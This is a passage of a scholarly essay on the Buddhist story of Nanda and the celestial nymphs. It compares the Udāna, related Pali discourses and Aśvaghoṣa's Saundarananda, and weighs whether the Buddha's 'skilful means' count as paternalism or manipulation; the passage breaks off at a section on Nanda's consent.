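# The Buddha, Nanda and the Celestial Nymphs: Using One Craving to Undo Another

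## Nanda, the nymphs and the question the story raises

The story of Nanda and the nymphs is a short narrative from the Pali canon, the scriptures of the Theravāda Buddhists of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia. Nanda, a half-brother of the Buddha, has become a monk but cannot stop thinking about a woman he left behind, and he tells the other monks that he is going home. The Buddha takes him by the arm to a heaven, where five hundred nymphs are waiting on the king of the gods, and asks him whether the nymphs or the woman are lovelier. Nanda says the nymphs are far lovelier. The Buddha guarantees that Nanda will get them, so Nanda agrees to stay. The other monks hear of the bargain and mock him as a hired man. Ashamed, he goes off to practise alone, and soon he has no desire left for anyone. He then releases the Buddha from the guarantee. The oldest surviving account is in the Udāna, a collection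 of eighty short discourses, and Thanissaro Bhikkhu's English translation of it is titled *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*.

### Nanda and the woman he left

The monks in the Udāna call Nanda the Buddha's brother and the son of his maternal aunt. King Suddhodana of the Sakyan clan married two sisters, Māyā and Mahāpajāpatī Gotamī. Māyā died seven days after giving birth to the Buddha, and Mahāpajāpatī, who gave birth to Nanda, brought up her sister's child. Nanda was therefore the Buddha's half-brother through their father and his cousin through their mothers. A note to the translation in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Udāna 3* gives the same parentage.

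Nanda may also have given up a claim to the Sakyan throne when he became a monk. The 84000 project, which translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English, counts him among the possible heirs in its introduction to *The Sūtra of Nanda’s Going Forth* (2022), though none of the texts about his ordination mentions the succession. His age is uncertain. The Pali commentators say he was born a few days after the Buddha, but Tan (2009) objects in *(Arahatta) Nanda Sutta* that this would make him about thirty-six at his wedding, late for a nobleman, and suggests he may have been some fifteen years younger.

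The woman changes from text to text. In the Udāna she is a Sakyan girl with her hair half-combed, who looks up as Nanda leaves and asks him to hurry back. She is known there only as *janapadakalyāṇī*, "the country's beauty". Later Pali writers call her Nandā, which Tan thinks may be another epithet meaning "Nanda's own", and they sometimes confuse her with Nanda's sister, who had the same name. The Sanskrit poet Aśvaghoṣa, in *Handsome Nanda*, makes her Nanda's wife, Sundarī, and gives the couple a happy and playful marriage. This change affects any judgment of the Buddha's conduct, because in the poem he ends a marriage and overrides Sundarī's wishes as well as Nanda's. The Udāna reveals almost nothing about the girl, and the Buddha there is holding Nanda to a monastic life he has already taken up.

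### Craving, the holy life and heaven

Craving (Pali *taṇhā*, Sanskrit *tṛṣṇā*) is the thirst for pleasure or existence that Buddhism considers the cause of suffering. In the Buddhist account, a person who gets what he craves has a short respite before the craving returns, often for something more, and it carries him from one life to the next. Nanda is troubled by a form of craving called passion (*rāga*), which is lust or strong attachment to a particular object. Changing the object does not help, since the trouble lies in the attachment. The story therefore looked odd even to Buddhists, because the Buddha appears to treat Nanda's passion for one woman by giving him a passion for five hundred nymphs.

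The holy life (*brahmacariya*) is the celibate life of training under the Buddha. It includes rules of conduct and meditation, but celibacy is the part Nanda finds unbearable. A monk may give up the training and return to lay life, and in the Udāna Nanda announces that he will do so.

The training ends when a person becomes an arahat, someone who has ended craving and will not be reborn. Tan describes the attainment as the destruction of the mental "influxes", which include sensual desire, the desire for continued existence, and ignorance. An arahat has no cravings left to restrain, unlike a person of unusual self-control, who still wants things but holds back. So if Nanda succeeds completely at the holy life, he will no longer want the reward he was promised for it.

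Heaven is part of the round of rebirth. Good conduct can lead to a long and very pleasant life among the gods, but that life ends and another birth follows, possibly a much worse one. The Buddha takes Nanda to the Heaven of the Thirty-three, ruled by Sakka (Indra in Sanskrit), which Tan notes is among the lowest of the Buddhist heavens. For a monk, rebirth there could even count as a failure. The Sanskritist Linda Covill (2005), in *Apsarases*, retells a commentator's tale about a monk who dies of exertion while meditating and wakes up in this heaven. He sees the beautiful nymphs approaching, realises he has missed liberation, and calls them demons. In one northern version of Nanda's story, as 84000 summarises it, the Buddha later takes him to the hells to see what will follow his stay with the nymphs.

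### What a nymph was

The word "nymph" here translates Pali *accharā* and Sanskrit *apsaras*, a celestial woman of Indra's heaven who sings, dances and is always beautiful. An Indian audience would have known her as both a seducer and a reward, and Covill collects the evidence from the older hymns and the epics. In the *Mahābhārata*, the longer of the two great Sanskrit epics, Indra worries about the power that sages build up through austerity, so he sends nymphs to seduce them. Sages who stay celibate are rewarded with nymphs as sexual partners in heaven. Men who were brave in battle or careful in ritual could expect the same reward.

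Pali texts mostly portray nymphs differently. In the *Vimānavatthu*, a collection of stories about people enjoying the results of their good deeds in heaven, nymphs appear in retinues of up to 100,000. They wait on their lords and ladies and make music, but are never potential lovers. Most of those they serve are women, and Covill suggests that Buddhists may have reshaped heaven partly to appeal to female donors. In another Pali tale, the nymph Alambusā is sent to seduce an ascetic and later asks, as a favour, never to have to do such a thing again.

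The older idea did not vanish. The Pali monastic code tells of a monk named Sudinna, whose family wants him back. They dress up his former wife and send her to him, and she asks what the nymphs are like for whom he stays celibate. He answers that he does not do it for nymphs and calls her "sister", at which she faints. Her question only makes sense if people commonly suspected monks of being celibate for this reward. Unlike Sudinna, Nanda openly accepts that this is his motive, with the Buddha as his guarantor. His companions despise him because he has confirmed what outsiders said about monks. Covill finds no other early Buddhist legend that foregrounds the nymphs' sexuality, and she reports considerable unease about it among Buddhist interpreters.

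### The texts and their dates

The story survives in at least three languages. None of the early versions has a firm date, and several of the works that contain it grew over a long period.

- *Udāna*, probably the last centuries BCE. Covill places it among the oldest Pali texts. Monks passed it on by memory before anyone wrote it down, which Theravāda tradition puts in the first century BCE. Cousins (2013), in *The Early Development of Buddhist Literature and Language in India*, re-examines that event and derives the Pali language itself from a written language in wide use across India in the last centuries BCE. The prose and the verse within the collection may differ in age, as explained below.

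- *Milindapañha* ("The Questions of Milinda"), around the beginning of the Common Era, according to Access to Insight's *Milindapañha*. It is a dialogue between a Greek king and a Buddhist monk. This date may not hold for the passage about Nanda, which Covill locates on page 169 of the standard Pali edition. De Notariis (2022), in *The Buddhist Text Known in Pāli as Milindapañha*, points out that the Chinese versions preserve an earlier stage of the work and match only the first 89 pages. The Chinese translation has a disputed date too: later Chinese cataloguers put it between 317 and 420 CE, while the Japanese scholar Kōgen Mizuno argued for about 200 CE.

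- *Saundarananda* ("Handsome Nanda"), early second century CE on Covill's dating. Others place part of the poet's life in the first century. The poem had no Chinese or Tibetan translation and no commentary, so the usual outside checks on a date are missing.

- The northern versions, of uncertain date. The monastic code of the Mūlasarvāstivāda school, a branch of Buddhism that flourished in northern India, has a long account, and so does a related discourse, *The Teaching to Nanda on Entry into the Womb*. Scholars generally place the code in the first several centuries CE, and the pilgrim Yijing's Chinese translation, from the early eighth century, supplies a latest possible date. A separate short sūtra, in Tibetan by the early ninth century, has no nymphs at all: the Buddha persuades Nanda to become a monk by argument, chiefly about how rare it is to be born human and to meet a buddha.

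- The Pali commentaries, fifth century CE or somewhat later. Tan puts Buddhaghosa, the best-known commentator, in the early fifth century and Dhammapāla, who explained the Udāna, shortly after him. Other scholars move Dhammapāla to the sixth century or beyond. Both men worked from older material, so an explanation may be older than the commentary that contains it.

The Udāna needs further caution because each of its discourses combines a prose story with a closing utterance by the Buddha, usually in verse, and the story may have been added later. In *Saṁyukta-āgama Studies*, Anālayo (2015) compared the collection with a Chinese counterpart translated in 399 CE. Most of the Pali utterances have a match in the Chinese collection, but few of the stories do, and he found only three cases in which the same story introduces the same utterance. He also found that neighbouring verses in the first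 four chapters tend to share words, as when Nanda's verse and the next one both refer to the thorn of sensual desire. Such links help a reciter remember the order only if no prose comes in between. Anālayo concludes that monks first memorised these verses alone and that the stories mostly came later.

Nanda's story does appear in the Chinese collection, but with different verses, and another Chinese collection, the *Ekottarika-āgama*, attaches it to still others. Most likely, the tale circulated widely among Buddhist schools and the Pali editors joined it to an existing verse. It is therefore early by the standards of Buddhist literature, but it cannot serve as a record of something the historical Buddha did. This matters little for the ethical question, because the texts still preserve a method that generations of Buddhists attributed to their teacher and felt obliged to defend.

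### Naming what the Buddha did

Buddhists call this method skilful means (*upāya*), which means teaching fitted to the hearer's present condition, sometimes through indirect or apparently misleading steps. The term implies approval. A critic might prefer one of three modern terms. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices or wants, without consent, for that person's own good. Manipulation is influence that exploits a weakness or bypasses a person's judgment, although philosophers dispute its exact definition. Desire steering is deliberately trying to change what a person wants, as distinct from helping them get it.

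These descriptions can all be true of one act. The last is the easiest to apply to Nanda, but it does not settle the question by itself, since good teachers and advertisers both do it. Nanda came to the Buddha with a firm wish to go home. He left heaven with a different wish, which the Buddha had deliberately produced, and he eventually lost both. Whether the Buddha also manipulated him depends on details that differ between the versions, especially what Nanda understood when he accepted the guarantee.

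Readers have felt the difficulty without this vocabulary. Covill, who translated Aśvaghoṣa's poem, recalls that her mother read the draft and asked, "Why couldn't the Buddha just leave them alone?" In Covill's reading, the poet's main reply is that the end justifies the means, because Nanda gains a far higher happiness than the one he lost. She adds that whether readers agree will depend on whether they accept the Buddhist view that satisfied desire is only ever a second-rate pleasure. Someone who thinks a loving marriage is among the best things in life has no reason to accept the reply.

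The story gives the Buddha two advantages that an ordinary teacher, parent or doctor lacks. He has no craving of his own, so he wants nothing from Nanda, and he can see into Nanda's mind. In the Udāna, he knows that Nanda is free before Nanda comes to tell him. Ordinary people have mixed motives and have to guess what another person needs, and a wrong guess could leave that person with a worse passion than the one he started with. Does a good outcome justify arousing a desire in someone in order to remove his desires, and if it does, would anyone but a Buddha be justified in doing so?

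## The oldest account, in the Udāna

In the Udāna, the Buddha only questions Nanda, shows him the nymphs and guarantees that he will get them. Other monks mock Nanda, and his own practice frees him. Judging the method therefore requires separating the effect of the nymphs from the effect of what happened afterwards.

### The complaint and the offer

The story opens at Jeta's Grove, a monastery near the city of Sāvatthī. Nanda tells many of the monks that he takes no delight in the holy life, cannot keep it up, and will give up the training. His phrase for going home literally means "returning to what is inferior", which reflects the monks' low opinion of lay life. One of the monks tells the Buddha, who sends for Nanda, confirms the report with him and asks why he wants to leave.

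Nanda answers that he keeps remembering the girl with half-combed hair who asked him to hurry back. He doesn't complain about the food, the rules or the other monks. Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Discourse about Nanda* notes that the words for the half-combed hair have an unusual grammatical ending, closer to Sanskrit than to normal Pali, and suggests that it may preserve something Nanda really said. This evidence is weak, especially if the prose is later than the verse that follows it. Still, the half-combed hair is the most specific detail in a story otherwise full of stock phrases.

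The Buddha takes Nanda by the arm, and they are in heaven as quickly as a strong man might bend or straighten his elbow. He doesn't argue that beauty fades or that Nanda would regret leaving. The nymphs waiting on Sakka are "dove-footed" in the Pali, which Ireland translates as "pink-footed" in *Nanda Sutta*. The Buddha asks Nanda to compare them with the girl.

Nanda himself introduces the monkey, saying that next to the nymphs the girl is like a mutilated monkey with its ears and nose cut off. In later versions he sees a monkey on the way to heaven and the Buddha asks him to compare it with the girl, but the Udāna has no such scene. Nanda adds that she is not worth even a fraction of the nymphs, a formula that Tan finds in several other discourses, so part of his contempt is conventional. The change is still abrupt. Moments earlier, the memory of this girl had made monastic life unbearable,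 and the Buddha has said nothing against her.

The Buddha then tells Nanda to take delight and declares himself surety (*pāṭibhoga*) for five hundred nymphs, which makes him answerable for Nanda receiving them. Nanda had complained that he was *anabhirata*, "without delight", and the Buddha replies with *abhirama*, "take delight", from the same verb. Nanda uses the verb again when he accepts, saying that if the Buddha is his surety, he will delight in the holy life.

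Nanda is the one who states the bargain as an "if"; the Buddha never explicitly says that the nymphs are a reward for staying. This is a weak defence of the Buddha, since they had been discussing only whether Nanda would stay, and he does not correct Nanda's understanding of the offer. But Nanda himself says what he will stay for, which matters when his companions hear about it.

Nanda's passion is now at least as strong as before, but he must stay in the order to satisfy it, whereas he would have had to leave to be with the girl. The Buddha has removed the conflict between Nanda's desire and his training without reducing the desire. If nothing else had happened, Nanda would probably have had his nymphs and then been born again.

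### The hired man

Back at Jeta's Grove, the monks hear of the bargain, and Nanda's companions start calling him *bhataka*, a man who works for wages, and *upakkitaka*, which Ireland translates as "menial" and Ancient Buddhist Texts as "lackey". Tan explains that *upakkitaka* can mean either someone who has been bought, like a slave, or a buyer, which would imply that Nanda treats the holy life as something to purchase. He prefers "buyer" because he takes the companions to be young monks close to Nanda, and "slave" would be very strong language among friends.

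They also call him "Venerable". In a note to *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, Thanissaro Bhikkhu explains that monks did not normally address one another so formally while the Buddha was alive, and he takes the title as sarcasm.

In the Udāna, nobody mocks Nanda when he announces that he cannot bear celibacy and is going home. A monk was free to leave, and leaving was at worst a sad failure. His companions despise a monk who stays for a reward. The guarantee therefore kept Nanda in the order but also gave his companions a reason to despise him.

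Nanda is humiliated, ashamed and disgusted. The same three Pali verbs occur in a short discourse that the American monk Bodhi translates in *Deva*. There the Buddha asks his monks to imagine wanderers from other sects asking whether they live the holy life in order to be reborn among the gods. The monks agree that they would feel repelled, humiliated and disgusted. He then argues that monks who feel this way about a heavenly lifespan, beauty and power should feel it much more about their own misconduct. Nanda reacts to the accusation as the Buddha expected any monk to react, but in his case the accusation is true. The three verbs are a set phrase that also appears elsewhere, so they do not prove that the composer of one discourse knew the other. They do suggest that early Buddhists would have thought well of Nanda for being ashamed.

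The Udāna connects Nanda's shame with the names his companions call him. Tan argues that Nanda also now recognises his own lust and sees that it does not fit with being a monk. This is plausible, because Nanda had easier ways to escape mere embarrassment. He could have gone home as he first intended, or told the Buddha in front of everyone that he no longer wanted the nymphs. Instead, he goes off alone to practise.

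No sentence in the Udāna describes Nanda losing his desire for the nymphs before he becomes an arahat. The Buddha's guarantee stands throughout his retreat, and he may have begun it still hoping for them, while also wanting to be a monk his friends could not laugh at. The Udāna supports only the order of events: mockery, shame, solitary practice and, at the end of the practice, no desire for anyone. It does not support the usual assumption that shame ended his desire before the practice began.

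The Udāna describes Nanda's practice in one sentence. He lives secluded, heedful, ardent and resolute, and before long reaches the goal for which people rightly become monks. This is the canon's standard description of a monk becoming an arahat, and it doesn't specify what he meditated on or how long it took. The practice is the only step in the story that removes his craving. The nymphs had given that craving a new object, and shame had given him a reason to do something harder than wait.

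Late one night a deity tells the Buddha that Nanda is free, and the same knowledge arises in the Buddha's mind. In the morning Nanda comes to release him from the promise. The Buddha replies that he was free of it from the moment Nanda's mind was free. The Pali uses forms of the same verb to say that Nanda frees the Buddha, that Nanda's mind is freed, and that the Buddha is freed from his promise.

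On this view of promises, the Buddha was bound only as long as Nanda wanted the nymphs, so his formally releasing the Buddha changed nothing. The promise had also become impossible to keep, since an arahat is not reborn among nymphs or anywhere else. Later readers disagree about whether this made the guarantee a lie, but Nanda does not complain.

### Whether the Buddha planned the shaming

The Udāna does not explain how the news got out. The monks "heard" it, and their talk is full of the Pali word *kira*, "it seems" or "they say", which marks hearsay. Only the Buddha and Nanda had come back from heaven, so the news presumably came from one of them.

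The Buddha may not have planned the teasing. Once he has brought Nanda home, he drops out of the story until the deity visits him. He sends nobody to tease Nanda and makes no comment on the teasing. Nanda had already told a crowd of monks that he was unhappy, so he could easily have told them about the guarantee too. If the teasing was unplanned, the guarantee was a way to keep Nanda in the order, where something better might happen to him, as it later did.

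Tan gives the other reading. In his summary of the story, which draws on the commentaries, the Buddha himself tells the monks, and Nanda's companions in particular, what happened. The canon's general picture of the Buddha gives this some support. He can read minds, and in the discourse about the wanderers he knows precisely how monks feel about celibacy for the sake of heaven. Such a teacher would almost certainly have foreseen what Nanda's friends would make of five hundred nymphs. If he did plan it, he used the nymphs to put Nanda in a position that he would find intolerable once other people saw it, and never meant them as the cure.

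The commentators wrote centuries later and had a motive for filling the gap, since a Buddha whose plan depended on gossip would look careless. He may also have expected the teasing and let it happen without starting it. The Udāna rules out none of these readings, but the discourse reads more naturally without a plan. A storyteller who wanted the audience to admire a two-stage scheme would probably have included the Buddha's part in the second stage.

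What anyone could learn from the story depends on whether the Buddha arranged the mockery. If he did, he used both Nanda's lust and his fear of contempt without telling him. If he did not, the method by itself only got Nanda to stay celibate in the hope of nymphs, and a teacher who copied it would have no reason to expect more.

### Desire against desire in other discourses

In two other canonical discourses, both set at Kosambī, the Buddha's cousin and attendant Ānanda defends the idea that a person can use desire to end desire. Neither defence fits the story of the nymphs well.

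One of them is AN 4.159, from the Aṅguttara Nikāya, a large collection that arranges discourses by the number of items they list. It concerns another lovesick member of the order, a nun who sends Ānanda a message that she is gravely ill and asks him to visit. According to the commentary, she is in love with him. In the translation on dhamma.gift's *The Bhikkhunī*, she covers herself from the head down and lies on her bed when she sees him coming. A note there describes a Chinese parallel in which she uncovers herself, then feels ashamed and dresses when Ānanda turns away.

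Ānanda tells her that the body originates from food, craving, conceit and sexual intercourse. A person can rely on food to abandon food, eating only what will keep the body fit for practice. A person can also rely on craving to abandon craving, as when a monk hears that another monk has become an arahat and wonders, "When will I?" Relying on that craving, he later abandons craving. Conceit works in a similar way. The monk hears the same news and thinks, "Why, so can I!", and this rivalry leads him to abandon conceit.

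Ānanda treats intercourse differently, saying only that the Buddha has declared "the demolition of the bridge" (*setughāta*). The phrase is obscure, and Olds compares several translations in *Beggar Lady*. Woodward, in an older version, writes of breaking down the bridge that is in sexual intercourse, which Olds thinks could refer to the moment when a being between lives enters a womb. Thanissaro translates the phrase as "the cutting off of the bridge". Olds concludes that food, craving and conceit are bridges in the sense that they lead to further life but can also carry someone to freedom, whereas intercourse cannot serve as a bridge to freedom.

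The grammar supports him, since Ānanda uses the word *nissāya*, "in dependence on", for food, craving and conceit but not for intercourse. Bodhi reads the passage the same way in a note quoted in Tan's *The Discourse to a Nun (on Craving)* (2005). He says food, craving and conceit have a skilful use on the way to becoming an arahat, but sexuality has none.

Nanda's desire for the nymphs in heaven most likely falls under the exception for sex rather than the permission for craving. A defender of the Buddha could point out that the word in the exception, *methuna*, means the act of intercourse, and that Nanda only looks at the nymphs and hopes. But the nun had not committed the act either. She had fallen in love and sent a dishonest message, and Ānanda evidently thought she needed to hear the exception. In the Chinese version, he speaks of severing sexual desire by not indulging it. The Pali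 commentary also explains the "demolition" as covering both the thing and its condition, and desire is an obvious condition of sex.

Ānanda also gives only one example of useful craving, the longing to be free, and the commentary, as Tan reports it, limits the permission to that longing.

Ānanda's other defence, in SN 51.15, *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, shows why the object of desire matters so much. Uṇṇābha asks him the aim of the holy life, and Ānanda says it is to abandon desire. Asked how, he lists four kinds of concentration, one of them based on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would never end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. He has a point, since if removing each desire takes a new one, one will always be left over.

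Ānanda answers by asking Uṇṇābha whether he had wanted to come to the monastery that morning, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha agrees that it did. Ānanda says that a monk's desire to become an arahat subsides in the same way when he becomes one. The word for desire here is *chanda*, which is broader and more neutral than *taṇhā*, craving, and can describe an ordinary intention to go somewhere. The word for monastery, *ārāma*, also means a park, and Reading Faithfully's *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* has Uṇṇābha walking to a park.

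The answer works because becoming an arahat ends all craving, including the desire to become one, so Uṇṇābha's regress stops. Arriving at a park ends only the desire to go there. Arriving among the nymphs would be more like arriving at the park, or worse, since in the Buddhist account enjoying them would feed the craving. If the Buddha had only replaced the girl with the nymphs, he would have started the regress that worried Uṇṇābha, because Nanda would then have needed still lovelier beings to cure him of the nymphs. Instead, Nanda loses his desire for the nymphs on the way to becoming an arahat, without ever reaching them.

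The Methuna Sutta (AN 7.47 or 7.50, depending on the edition) is the hardest discourse to reconcile with the Buddha's offer. In Tan's (2007) translation, *Methuna Sutta*, a brahman named Jāṇussoṇī asks the Buddha whether he claims to be celibate. The Buddha says that he does, but that abstaining from sex is not enough. He lists seven "bonds of sexuality" that spoil a man's celibacy even if he never touches a woman sexually. They include letting women massage him, joking with them, gazing into their eyes and listening to them through a wall. The Buddha says of each bond that a man who enjoys it leads an impure holy life and is not free from suffering.

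Two other items on the list describe Nanda. One is recalling past laughter, talk and play with women, and its verb, *anussarati*, is the one Nanda uses when he tells the Buddha that he keeps recalling the girl. The other is living the holy life in the hope of becoming a god or, in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, "one in the retinue of the devas". Judged by this list, the Buddha replaced one of Nanda's bonds of sexuality with another. Nanda's new motive was arguably worse than the one on the list, because he hoped for women in heaven and the list refers only to heaven in general.

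The two discourses need not contradict each other. In the Methuna Sutta, the Buddha says that a man who relishes his bond is not free, but not that he can never become free. Nanda was not free while he was practising for nymphs, and became free when he was practising for something else, or at least differently. The discourses agree that far, but Nanda's story also raises the question of whether a teacher may put someone into a bond on purpose, which the Methuna Sutta does not address.

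The early discourses thus give little support to the nymphs as a means of ending craving, but rather more to the shame. Ānanda allowed a monk to rely on conceit in order to abandon it, and the commentary on his words describes a monk whose pride is hurt because someone else has become an arahat, and who works to become one himself. Nanda's pride is hurt for a different reason, since his friends insulted him and none of them is known to have been an arahat. But it also drives him to become an arahat, and it disappears when he does. If any part of the story follows Ānanda's pattern, it is Nanda's shame rather than his desire for the nymphs.

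The Buddha's treatment of Nanda looks stranger beside Ānanda's treatment of the nun. Nanda and the nun were both members of the order in love with someone they could not have. The Buddha showed Nanda nymphs more beautiful than the woman he loved, while Ānanda just talked to the nun. She got up and confessed, and according to the commentary her passion was gone by the time he finished. Anālayo (2021), in *Skill in Means and Mindfulness*, finds few references to skill in means in the early texts, and those few tie it closely to mindfulness and to keeping the mind wholesome. He considers the story of Nanda an early sign of a different conception. The story may therefore come from people who were starting to think about the Buddha's methods in a new way, which would explain why the nymphs are so hard to fit under any rule that Ānanda or the Buddha lays down elsewhere.

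### How the canon remembers Nanda

Nanda has two verses in the Theragāthā, a collection of poems attributed to early monks. In *Thag 2:19 Nanda*, he says that he used to pay attention in the wrong way and was vain, restless, fond of ornament and driven by sensual passion. Then, with the help of a Buddha "skilled in strategies", he practised appropriately and pulled his mind out of becoming, the process that leads to further lives. The Pali for "skilled in strategies" contains the word *upāya*, so Nanda, or whoever composed the verses in his name, credits the Buddha with skilful means in a canonical text.

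Nanda does not say what the means were, and his verses mention no girl, nymphs or mocking friends. They would suit any pupil of a clever teacher, though readers who know the Udāna will supply the missing details. He credits the Buddha with helping and himself with the practising and the pulling. The introduction in Rhys Davids's *Nanda* retells the commentary. In it, Nanda praises the Buddha's "excellent method" before he recites, and the Buddha ordains him "though Nanda wished it not". The reluctant ordination is absent from the Udāna, where the story starts with Nanda already a monk.

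The verses are the closest the canon comes to giving Nanda's considered opinion of what the Buddha did to him, and in them he approves. This is retrospective endorsement, in which a person approves of a change in their desires after it has happened. Nanda gives his approval as an arahat, and he had no chance to give or refuse it earlier, when he still wanted to go home.

Nanda's fondness for ornament comes up in other places. Tan describes a discourse in which he appears in carefully pressed robes, with painted eyes and a glazed bowl, and the Buddha tells him that this is no way for him to behave. In a story from the monastic code, he wears a robe the size of the Buddha's, and other monks mistake him for the Buddha from a distance. The Buddha scolds him and makes a rule about the size of robes. Tan thinks the painted eyes must belong to the time before Nanda became an arahat, and may show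 a man slightly unhinged by losing the woman he loved. Whatever their date, both episodes show the Buddha correcting Nanda's vanity with a direct rebuke rather than a heavenly journey.

The fullest description of Nanda's practice is AN 8.9, which Bodhi translates in *Nanda*. The Buddha says there that one could rightly call Nanda well-born, strong, graceful and "strongly prone to lust". He explains that Nanda can still live the holy life completely and purely because he follows a routine. Before Nanda looks in any direction, he considers it fully so that longing and dejection will not flow in on him when he looks. He eats only to keep his body going. He walks and sits in meditation through the day and the first part of the night, lies down on his right side for the middle part, intending to get up, and then resumes. He knows his feelings, perceptions and thoughts as they arise, while they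 last and as they disappear.

In AN 8.9, the Buddha does not mention the fiancée or the nymphs, though Bodhi mentions both in a note. The Buddha's explanation could supply detail missing from the Udāna, which covers Nanda's practice in a single stock sentence, but it is unclear from AN 8.9 when Nanda kept to this routine. If he was still prone to lust at the time, he lived well with it by watching where he looked, before he got rid of it. In the canon's list of outstanding disciples, he is the foremost of the monks in guarding the senses.

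In AN 8.9, the Buddha describes what Nanda achieved as a complete and pure holy life. The Methuna Sutta uses the same phrase for the standard that a man fails to meet if he is celibate for the sake of heaven.

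## Aśvaghoṣa's poem: Nanda is made a monk against his will

The Udāna leaves out how Nanda became a monk. Aśvaghoṣa explains it in the *Saundarananda*, in a way that doesn't obviously reflect well on the Buddha. The Buddha manoeuvres Nanda into a monastery and orders his ordination, and when Nanda refuses, the Buddha presses him until he gives in. This matters because when Nanda later wants to go home in the poem, he is trying to leave a life he never chose.

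The *Saundarananda* is a *mahākāvya*, a long court poem in ornate Sanskrit. The Pandit Project's *Saundarananda* dates it to about 150 CE, a little later than Covill does, and counts eighteen cantos and more than 1,060 verses. Roma Chaudhuri points out that the poem's only information about Aśvaghoṣa is a note at the end, which identifies him as a monk and teacher from Sāketa and a great poet. According to Mike Cross, a Zen practitioner who translated the poem, in *Convenient Fictions, Irreligious Irony, & Golden Sitting* (2015), the standard edition rests on two manuscripts from Nepal, one apparently a copy of the other. A fragment found in Central Asia dates from about the second or third century CE, so the poem is unlikely to be much later than the usual date.

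### The promise, the bowl and the blocked road

Canto 4 opens with Nanda and Sundarī at the top of their palace while the rest of the family takes an interest in the Buddha's preaching. Sundarī paints her face and Nanda holds the mirror. He breathes on it to tease her, she throws a flower at him, and he bows at her feet in mock terror. Meanwhile the Buddha comes to the house for alms. The servants are busy grinding perfumes and threading garlands, nobody notices him, and he leaves with nothing. When a maid reports this, Nanda is shaken and begs Sundarī to let him go and pay his respects.

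In Cross's translation, *Canto 4*, Nanda's wife agrees on condition that he comes back before the paint on her face is dry. She will punish him if he dawdles and take him in her arms if he hurries. "I will," says Nanda (4.34–37). The exchange is playful, but he has promised to return, and he asked permission only for a short visit.

Once Sundarī is out of sight, Nanda hurries downstairs, but he hangs back when he hears her anklets. Aśvaghoṣa compares him to a boat struggling upstream, with reverence for the Buddha drawing him forward and love for his wife holding him back (4.42–44).

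Nanda finds the Buddha in the street, surrounded by admirers. According to *Canto 5*, before the two have spoken, the Buddha turns down another road, partly to get away from the crowd and partly because he wants to take hold of Nanda, who is turning for home (5.5). Nanda catches up, bows and invites him to eat at the palace. The Buddha declines with a sign. Nanda decides to go home, and the Buddha hands him his alms bowl (5.11).

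A respectful younger brother could hardly walk off with the bowl, but Nanda tries, edging away with it in his hands and his eyes on the Buddha, whose attention seems to be elsewhere. The Buddha then confuses him by blocking his way to the main road (5.13–14), though Aśvaghoṣa doesn't explain how he blocks it.

Cross translates the verb here as "bamboozled". The Sanskrit, *vimohayām āsa*, comes from the same root as *moha*, delusion, which Buddhists count among the basic causes of suffering. Later in the canto the Buddha uses the word *moha* when he tells Nanda to abandon the "net of delusion" that he calls his love (5.45). The Buddha therefore deliberately causes in Nanda a little of the delusion he wants to cure, and Aśvaghoṣa, who is fond of wordplay, probably noticed this.

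### Why the Buddha does not let him go

Aśvaghoṣa interrupts the story to justify what the Buddha has just done (5.15–18). The Buddha saw that Nanda had a great deal of passion and very little wisdom, which is the seed of liberation. Someone with a strong motive of his own is freed by the slightest prompting, without effort, but someone whose mind follows outside conditions (*pratyaya*) must make an effort and depend on another person. Nanda was led by conditions and "became absorbed into whomever he depended on", so the Buddha made the effort for him, wishing to lift him out of the mire of love.

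In Cross's translation of the line about dependence, such a person struggles because he depends on others. The Sanskrit can also mean that he gets free by depending on someone. That reading suits the argument better, since Aśvaghoṣa next describes the Buddha working to free Nanda.

If Aśvaghoṣa is right about Nanda, the Buddha was only replacing Sundarī's influence with a better one. Had the Buddha left him alone, Nanda would have gone home and been led by her rather than choosing freely. The scene on the palace stairs supports this, because Nanda's resolve there changes with what he last saw or heard.

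The rest of the story supports it less well. Nanda goes on wanting his wife while living among monks under the Buddha's own teaching, where a man shaped by his surroundings ought to have settled down. Sundarī is also at least as absorbed in Nanda as he is in her, and by this standard few happily married people would count as running their own lives. And the passage shows only that Nanda needs a guide. Aśvaghoṣa gives no separate argument that the guide may take him by a trick before trying to persuade him.

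### The refusal and the two similes

Nanda follows the Buddha to the monastery, squirming and thinking of Sundarī's paint, which is still wet. The Buddha pities him, lays a hand on his head and preaches that death may come at any time, that pleasures satisfy people no better than offerings satisfy a fire, and that grief cannot hurt a man who has stopped clinging (5.22–32). Nanda, "sinking inside", answers "So be it!" (5.33), and the Buddha tells Ānanda to ordain him. But Nanda goes up to Ānanda and says, "I won't go forth" (5.35), meaning that he won't leave home and become a monk.

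Ānanda reports the refusal, and the Buddha tries again (5.37–49). He reminds Nanda that his elder brother and his cousins have all become monks, and compares him to a man who lies down to sleep in a burning house. He defends his bluntness by comparing himself to a nurse who holds an infant firmly while she takes out the soil it has put in its mouth (5.47), and to a doctor who restrains a patient and gives him bitter medicine (5.48). Nanda replies that he will do everything the Buddha says (5.50). Ānanda leads him off writhing and cuts off his hair while he weeps (5.51–52).

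The Buddha offers the similes as a defence of harsh words, but we can reasonably read them as a defence of the whole procedure. The nurse and the doctor both use their hands, and Aśvaghoṣa has already described the Buddha's conduct in the street with related verbs of seizing and pulling out.

The nurse overrides no judgment when she takes soil from an infant's mouth, because the infant does not know what soil is and cannot weigh reasons. Everyone else agrees that soil is bad to eat, and removing it takes a moment and deprives the child of nothing valuable. Nanda, by contrast, is a married adult who can say what he wants and keep to it under pressure, and he and the Buddha disagree about whether his marriage resembles a mouthful of soil.

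The doctor is a better comparison, because his patient can be an adult with a mind of his own. But patients generally want to be well, even if they hate the medicine, so a doctor who insists on it is serving an aim they share. Nanda has not come for treatment and does not think he is ill. A defender could answer that some illnesses, including passion, damage the patient's grasp of his own condition. Aśvaghoṣa later compares Nanda to an invalid who wants to die and so will not listen to his doctor (9.2).

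If, as this defence holds, passion disqualifies Nanda from judging his own good, the Buddha may disregard his "I won't". But Nanda is in the same state a few minutes later when he says that he will obey, so that answer should be disqualified too. The Buddha cannot comfortably treat him as a patient who is unable to decide for himself and also rely on his agreement.

### Whether Nanda consented

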